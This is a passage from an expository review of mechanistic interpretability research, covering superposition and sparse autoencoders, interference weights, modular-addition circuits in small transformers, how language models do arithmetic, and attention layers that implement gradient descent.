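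The measured overlaps are less informative than the exponent, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens cannot fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. But wider language models usually have more layers too, so the exponent may partly reflect depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the loss depends on depth, and that they did not study why language models would store all their features. They had to encourage the small model to do so by pushing the length of every direction towards 1.

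### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues listed three possible approaches if language models store features in superposition. Researchers could try to recover the features' directions from the activations, train models without superposition, or combine the two. Weight-sparse training later attempted the second approach in part.

The most common tool for recovering the directions is a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a small network. It takes an activation vector h from the language model and computes

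f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The list f has many more entries than h. Training minimises the difference between ĥ and h while penalising activity in f, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of f. Each column of W_d is then a candidate feature direction. The small model compressed a long list of features into a short vector, and the sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse that compression.

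In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied this method to the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer language model. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons. The features included one for Hebrew text and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters (Olah, Turner and Conerly, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025).

If the superposition hypothesis is right, we would expect to find interpretable features, but a sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions whether or not the language model uses them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so good scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Sparse autoencoders also sometimes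 split one feature of the network into several.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed success as practical tools. Shi and colleagues conclude that the recovered features are useful for detecting concepts or changing behaviour in particular settings. But *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a study of Gemma 2, Google's language model, in which a few readable features were not enough to control refusal. Inducing refusal required ablating 2,538 sparse-autoencoder features. When the researchers suppressed some features, others became active in their place, much as backup attention heads do.

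### Related features and features with several dimensions

The small model's features are independent, unlike those of real text and images. For example, a photograph that shows fur is likely to show ears and eyes too. If the two features in the smallest example always occurred together, each on 5 per cent of inputs, the opposite arrangement would lose them every time, and the error would be far higher than the one calculated for independent features.

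Elhage and colleagues already found that correlations between features changed how their networks arranged them. If two features often occurred together, the networks tended to place them at right angles. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with even less, they stored only a combination of the two. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

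Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied more realistic correlations by training networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. They found that overlaps between related words could help. Suppose two words have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, and both constants are −0.5. If both words are present, each output is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is correct. If only one is present, its output is 0.5 and the other's is 0. The arrangement is therefore accurate for words that usually appear together, and it still gives an output of 0 for a word that is absent. In the original small model's account of single active features, overlap is only harmful, so that account is incomplete for language.

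Some properties may also need more than one direction. A network could represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle, with Monday next to Tuesday. A sparse autoencoder might return seven separate features and leave out their order. *Spectral Superposition* argues that treating features as independent directions loses this kind of information. A polygon of directions could therefore result from packing unrelated features into a small space, as in the small model, or it could represent how the features relate to one another.

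### Interference weights

Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. Researchers can multiply the weight matrices between two features to calculate a virtual weight, the direct effect of one on the other. If the features share a small number of dimensions, training cannot set each virtual weight separately, so some are only by-products of the overlap. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

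In the original small model, every off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is an interference weight, which connects a feature to the wrong output. Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starting points. The useful weights matched across the two networks, but the interference weights were unrelated when training stopped early and still did not fully match after longer training. In a more complicated small model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

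In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer they had trained on English text and computer code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The product W_U W_E, the table of token pairs from the opening section, therefore has almost 17 million entries, but the two matrices that produce it together contain only about 2 million numbers.

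The model can complete the token "IN" with "E", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest entry for "IN" in that table favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has on the prediction makes it worse. The rest of the network usually outweighs this effect. This example is strong evidence that superposition produces harmful connections in a trained transformer, because it involves only tokens and does not depend on whether a sparse autoencoder found the right features.

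To examine the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a more readable approximation, and expanded the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each virtual weight on effectiveness, which measures how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is the average increase in loss when it is removed. Harmful weights therefore have negative helpfulness.

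Large virtual weights were not reliably helpful. Some were important, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the pieces of Chinese characters, while others had almost no effect. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, although helpful and harmful ones were mixed together at moderate levels. Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights first:

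| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the original model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33. Most virtual weights are evidently unnecessary, but removing 85 per cent still leaves about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of weights in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half the weights had a positive average helpfulness, but Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the benefit. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description. Their transcoder still contained some polysemantic features, so its imperfections may account for part of the remaining complexity.

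### Storing features and computing with them

The original small model only has to return its input, but a language model has to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When features were common, each neuron helped compute only one feature's absolute value. When each feature was active on only 0.1 per cent of inputs, every neuron helped compute several, and the networks still calculated useful approximations.

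In one arrangement for sharing this work, a neuron receives one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, and passes its activation to the two features' outputs with weights ½ and 2 respectively. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the first output its correct value of 1 but adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then subtracts enough from the second output to make it negative, and the final rectifier sets it to zero. If the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the second output its correct value of 1 and adds only ¼ to the first.

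Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may approximate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. The absolute-value experiment supports this possibility for one simple function. For harder computations, the number of features a layer can store is a poor guide to the number it can compute. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result about particular families of true-or-false tasks. Storing the answers to d of these tasks takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d, but a network of fixed depth and width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m answers. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of answers a layer can store but less than quadruples the limit on how many it can compute.

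## Modular addition in a small transformer and arithmetic in language models

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, is harder than the task of the absolute-value networks in the previous section. Researchers have worked out most of the steps by which a small transformer learns to do it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that their network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Language models also represent numbers partly as angles, but researchers disagree about whether these models add numbers in the same way.

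### Adding on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3. Each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The two angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the two angles. It needs the trigonometric identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

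For 210° and 240°, the first gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°. The network then scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to this point:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here w is the angle per step, which is 30° on the clock. The score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for c = 2 and c = 4, and −1 for c = 9, which is opposite 3 on the clock.

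Nanda and colleagues used addition modulo 113. On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring positions are about 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The trained network gets a larger margin by using five circles, with angles per step of w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6, because numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on some of the others.

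### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to look for circles in the weights. The vectors for the 113 numbers contained only six sizeable frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores had ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The rest of the matrix made up less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

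The activations matched too. Along each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation:

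| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| All but the five key frequencies removed from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, so all five are necessary. On their own, the five frequencies work better than the complete network.

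The evidence is weaker for the middle step, where the network combines a and b. Many neurons contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), as the identities require. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) points out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the computation that applies the identities.

### Why the network generalises so late

The network quickly learned to answer all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It differs from the plateaus of linear networks, where the training error itself stops falling for a while.

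Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could define two measures to detect it before it affected test accuracy. Restricted loss is calculated using only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it falls when the circular mechanism starts to work. Excluded loss is calculated on only the training pairs, with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the circular mechanism instead.

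| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circular mechanism thus forms gradually during the long period when test accuracy hardly changes. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later jump to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The circular mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it and eventually removes the memorised answers that were interfering with it. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and with none it did not happen. When the training set was large enough, training and test loss fell together.

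Barez and colleagues describe a more demanding test of this explanation. In 2023, Varma and others treated grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. They predicted and then confirmed two effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", late generalisation is only partial.

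Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Researchers can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the initial weights, and this size also separates the rich regime from the lazy one. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that only transformers grok, until others observed grokking in different kinds of network.

Calculating the two loss measures requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Researchers can therefore use them to explain a jump in accuracy afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would happen.

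### A second procedure: the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza. They call the procedure described above the Clock. One of their two main networks, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the Clock. The other, whose attention weights they fixed regardless of the input, used the Pizza. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which variable attention weights make possible. The network with fixed attention averaged the two number vectors instead.

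The average is the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3. They lie at 210° and 240°, so their midpoint is at 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is at 45°. Both midpoints are on the same straight line through the centre, as are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle of any midpoint gives the angle of the answer, since 2 × 45° = 90° and 2 × 225° = 450°, which is the same angle as 90°.

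The network can double an angle approximately without multiplying, because cos 2t is always within about 0.17 of |cos t| − |sin t|. Each absolute value takes two rectifiers, as in the networks of the previous section. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2024 analysis by Yip and others, who found that the neurons approximate an integral by a sum, a form of numerical integration.

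The two procedures give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The table gives the score of the correct answer on a 12-hour clock:

| Numbers | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
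| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 cannot be distinguished with a single pizza. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The network handles this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

### Telling the procedures apart

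Both networks reached perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements that did not depend on whether the answers were right. One compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two number vectors. These gradients are the same in the Pizza, where only the average of the vectors matters, but generally differ in the Clock. The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is low if the score of the correct answer depends mainly on the difference a − b.

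| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still fits fairly well because the two formulas share a factor. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a particular procedure unless researchers also test the alternatives.

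To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, they trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks with circular number vectors switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two, using different procedures for different circles.

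By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the vectors lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks to later work.

This is a serious problem for strong forms of universality, since the networks learned the same small task but used different procedures and even represented numbers differently. However, the scores of all the networks with circles contain cos(w(a + b − c)). Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the description includes. A 2025 paper by McCracken and others, cited in *Beyond the Readout* (2026), presents what they call a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition.

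### Circles in language models

Researchers still use the small transformer as a controlled setting for other questions. For instance, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds several "languages", each with its own tokens for the same numbers, to study how learning transfers between them. But language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, and they mostly need standard rather than modular addition.

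Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's number vectors showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These make sense in decimal notation, where the last digit repeats every ten numbers and evenness every two. The vectors also had a component that grew roughly in proportion to the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described each number a by a straight line and four circles, using a itself and

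cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With just one circle, the numbers would lie along a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they changed the first number in a prompt and then replaced its vector with one for the original number. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, this is denoising. They inserted either the actual vector or an approximation, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Principal components, a general-purpose method of compression, served as a comparison with the same number of dimensions as the helix. The table shows the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J:

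| Inserted vector | Addition | Subtracting 23 | Integer division by 5 | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved most of what the model needed. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not preserve it, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the number vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. For division and multiplication, the helix did worse than principal components and probably misses part of what the model uses.

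The researchers then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b from them, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for the answer. When the researchers kept 1 per cent of the neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model retained about 75 per cent of the performance.

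Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock. Their evidence is much stronger for the circles than for the Clock procedure. They did not determine how the MLP layers build the helix for a + b, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. A model that represents every number as a helix could produce a helix for the answer by either method. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric step and that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. The helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

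### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and came to a different conclusion: the models combine many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", instead of using one general algorithm. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and they covered all four basic operations.

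They first located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic by patching activations from one problem into another. In Llama 3 8B, the main model in their study, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model raise the score of the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for accurate answers.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one of the active neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

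The researchers tested the rules by ablation, disabling all neurons belonging to one rule and measuring accuracy on problems to which the rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on problems to which the rule did not apply. In another test, they used a problem's numbers and answer to predict which neurons the model relied on to solve it. Disabling those neurons harmed performance much more than disabling equally many neurons belonging to other rules.

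The categories came from people who looked at plots of the neurons' activity, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and those the rule covered exceeded 0.6, so the match could be far from perfect. The parts they located scored 0.96 on average on their main measure of faithfulness, but this measure is also lenient. It compares the score of the right answer with the highest score, so a model whose right answer always came a close second would do well on it while getting every problem wrong.

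They also looked for something like grokking in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. The rules developed gradually, and ablating them hurt performance at every stage, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. But they started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any change of mechanism before then.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

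*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. It uses attribution graphs, which trace the influence of readable features in a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The graph has two main paths. On one, features for the approximate values of the two numbers lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the two results together determine the answer without carrying.

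The step from the digits 6 and 9 to the digit 5 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The feature responsible for it was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a list of academic references where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit, and that the model uses it beyond the prompts where the researchers first found it.

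When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that prompt showed the same two paths as before. The researchers attribute the difference to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text and learns to add separately.

The evidence comes from a small number of case studies. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does.

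### How far the accounts agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same activity in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues would say that a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to a wave of period 10 in a + b. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, and both found periodic neurons.

The circles also lead to a division of labour much like the two paths in Haiku:

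| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, equivalent to 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle of period 100 gives the exact answer here in principle, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise it gives only an approximate size. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart and much easier to distinguish. The straight-line component is needed to distinguish 95 from 195, because all four periods divide 100 and both numbers therefore fall at the same point on every circle.

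Ordinary neurons also need intermediate steps, whichever account is right. If a neuron receives the two numbers separately, its values before the rectifier for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A neuron that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6, so it cannot respond to every sum of 5 and to nothing else. The features for pairs of digits in Haiku and the several MLP layers that build the sum in GPT-J could both be ways around this restriction.

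Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier features only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of their findings are hard to express as waves. For example, a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 doesn't follow a wave of period 100, which would also make it respond between 50 and 80. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation. The helix also fits multiplication and division less well.

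The three accounts disagree mainly about whether the models have a general algorithm for addition. The ablation experiments do not settle this. Even if a model used the Clock, disabling the neurons for sums ending in 5 would mainly affect those sums, just as the heuristic account predicts. The models' errors do not settle it either, since noise could make a general algorithm fail on some sums. To settle it, researchers would have to show how the neurons combine a and b, and compare that step with alternatives, as Zhong and colleagues did for the small networks. For now, the three accounts seem mostly to describe different parts of one process. The small transformer is a good guide to how language models represent numbers for addition, but nobody has shown that language models add those numbers by the same procedure.

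A single model may also use more than one procedure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares three models' accuracy on sums of different lengths with a formula that assumes the same procedure for every length. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt forced the models to work digit by digit in a prescribed way, the formula fitted all three. One explanation is that Gemini Pro normally uses different procedures for different lengths, but this hypothesis is based only on outputs. The studies of internal mechanisms can't test it because they cover only numbers short enough to be single tokens.

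Modular addition also occurs in ordinary language, in questions about months, weekdays and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and others found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for all of these, rather than using a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays. To find the month five months after October, the base-10 mechanism would compute 10 + 5 = 15, and a further step would have to turn 15 into March. The small transformer learned circles that fit its modulus of 113, so the two networks seem to work differently even on modular addition.

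## Attention layers built by hand to perform gradient descent

Researchers discovered the Clock and the Pizza by analyzing trained networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) instead began by choosing the weights of an attention layer by hand so that its output equals one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They then trained similar layers from random weights and compared them with the hand-built one.

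If language models contained layers like this, in-context learning would have a simple explanation. The language model would fit a much smaller model to the examples while processing the prompt. Attention layers can provably carry out gradient descent, and in experiments some small networks learn to do so when trained on suitable problems. Researchers still disagree about whether language models do it.

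### One step of gradient descent

The construction solves linear regression. A prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x. Each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input. The weights stay the same within a prompt but are chosen at random for each new one, so a network cannot memorise them during training and has to infer them from the examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on this task with 20-dimensional inputs.

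Gradient descent starts with a guess W and measures the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the query after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The last expression looks like attention, since it compares the query with each example and adds up the answers, weighted by the result. An ordinary head also applies a softmax, which converts the attention scores into weights that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out this step and multiplies each vector by its raw score.

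In the construction, each example's token holds an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, and the last token holds the query x with a zero in place of the answer. One pair of matrices selects the inputs, so the attention score of example i is xᵢ · x. A third matrix selects the answer and reverses its sign, and a fourth multiplies the result by η/N. The layer therefore adds −(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) to the zero in the last token. Reversing the sign at the output gives gradient descent's prediction.

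Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3, a starting weight of 0 and η/N = 0.2. Gradient descent moves the weight to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer computes:

| Example | Attention score | Value moved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −6, and reversing the sign gives 6. Gradient descent adds up the examples before multiplying by the query, while attention multiplies each example by the query first. With the softmax, the two attention weights would be 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of the answers would be 3.9.

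The layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's answer, so that a second layer can take another step. With a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the first layer moves the weight to 1 and replaces the answers 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to the weight, so the prediction rises from 3 to 4.5.

In ordinary text, an input and its answer occupy separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can copy them into the same token, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token, which suggests it had learned to copy.

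### Comparing the trained layer with the built one

For the main comparison, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They generated new problems at every training step and repeated the training from five random starting points. The hand-built layer has only one adjustable number, the step size, which they tuned on 10,000 problems. They compared the two layers on 10,000 validation problems.

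The two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did their sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each number in the query. Because both layers are linear in the query, these derivatives are the regression weights each layer inferred from the prompt. Since the sensitivities agree, the layers would agree on other queries too.

Both layers had a loss of about 0.2. An ideal method would have a loss of zero, because ten examples without noise normally determine ten weights exactly. The trained layer thus made the same errors as a single gradient step, which is better evidence that the two use the same procedure than matching correct answers would be.

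The researchers also compared the weights themselves. Doubling one matrix and halving another can leave the output unchanged, so they first corrected for such differences in scale. They then averaged the trained and hand-built weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original ones. Networks that compute the same function can fail this test. For example, the two networks in the opening section both return the larger of two numbers, but averaging their weights makes the hidden neuron's input weights cancel, so the resulting network returns (x + y)/2.

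The two layers also matched outside the training conditions. When the inputs were larger than in training, the errors of both layers rose equally. When the researchers applied each layer 50 times in a row, with every update reduced to 75 per cent of its size, both losses fell steadily and by the same amount. But the match depended on varied training data. With only 128 training problems, reused throughout training, the trained layer did not learn gradient descent. With more than 2,048, the two layers agreed almost perfectly.

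*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training is not guaranteed to find the weights an algorithm requires. Theory helps explain why training does find them for a single linear attention layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the result in its title for this type of layer. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a related proof shows that the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which can use different step sizes for different directions in the data. A single linear layer can compute little else that is useful for this task, so the match is weaker evidence about networks that have more options.

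### Deeper and more realistic networks

Networks with five linear attention layers outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also changes the inputs between steps:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ · xⱼ)

With a suitable γ, this makes the inputs vary more evenly across directions, so one step size works better for all of them. To match the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a value of γ for each layer. Averaging the weights now increased the loss, so the evidence for the deeper network comes mainly from its behaviour.

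Ordinary attention, which includes a softmax, matched gradient descent less well. A single head performed worse than one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because one can subtract most of the distortion that the softmax introduces in the other. The trained heads' weights showed this cancellation. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step left out of the transformer equations in the opening section, also reduced both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

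Von Oswald and colleagues extended the construction to nonlinear problems by placing an MLP layer before the attention layer. The MLP transforms the inputs, and attention then takes a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. In an experiment with sine waves, a trained network closely matched a control network whose attention weights they had set by hand.

### Which algorithm the predictions match

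*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) trained standard transformers, with the softmax and MLP layers, on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs, and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. The 16-layer network agreed best with least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. The squared difference between their predictions was below 0.01. When there were too few examples to determine the weights, the network's predictions still matched those of least squares, which in that case selects the solution with the smallest weights.

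When the answers contained noise, the closest match was ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. The penalty that fitted best was the one that Bayesian statistics prescribes for that amount of noise. Without noise, the best match depended on the number of layers:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
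| 8 or more | Least squares |

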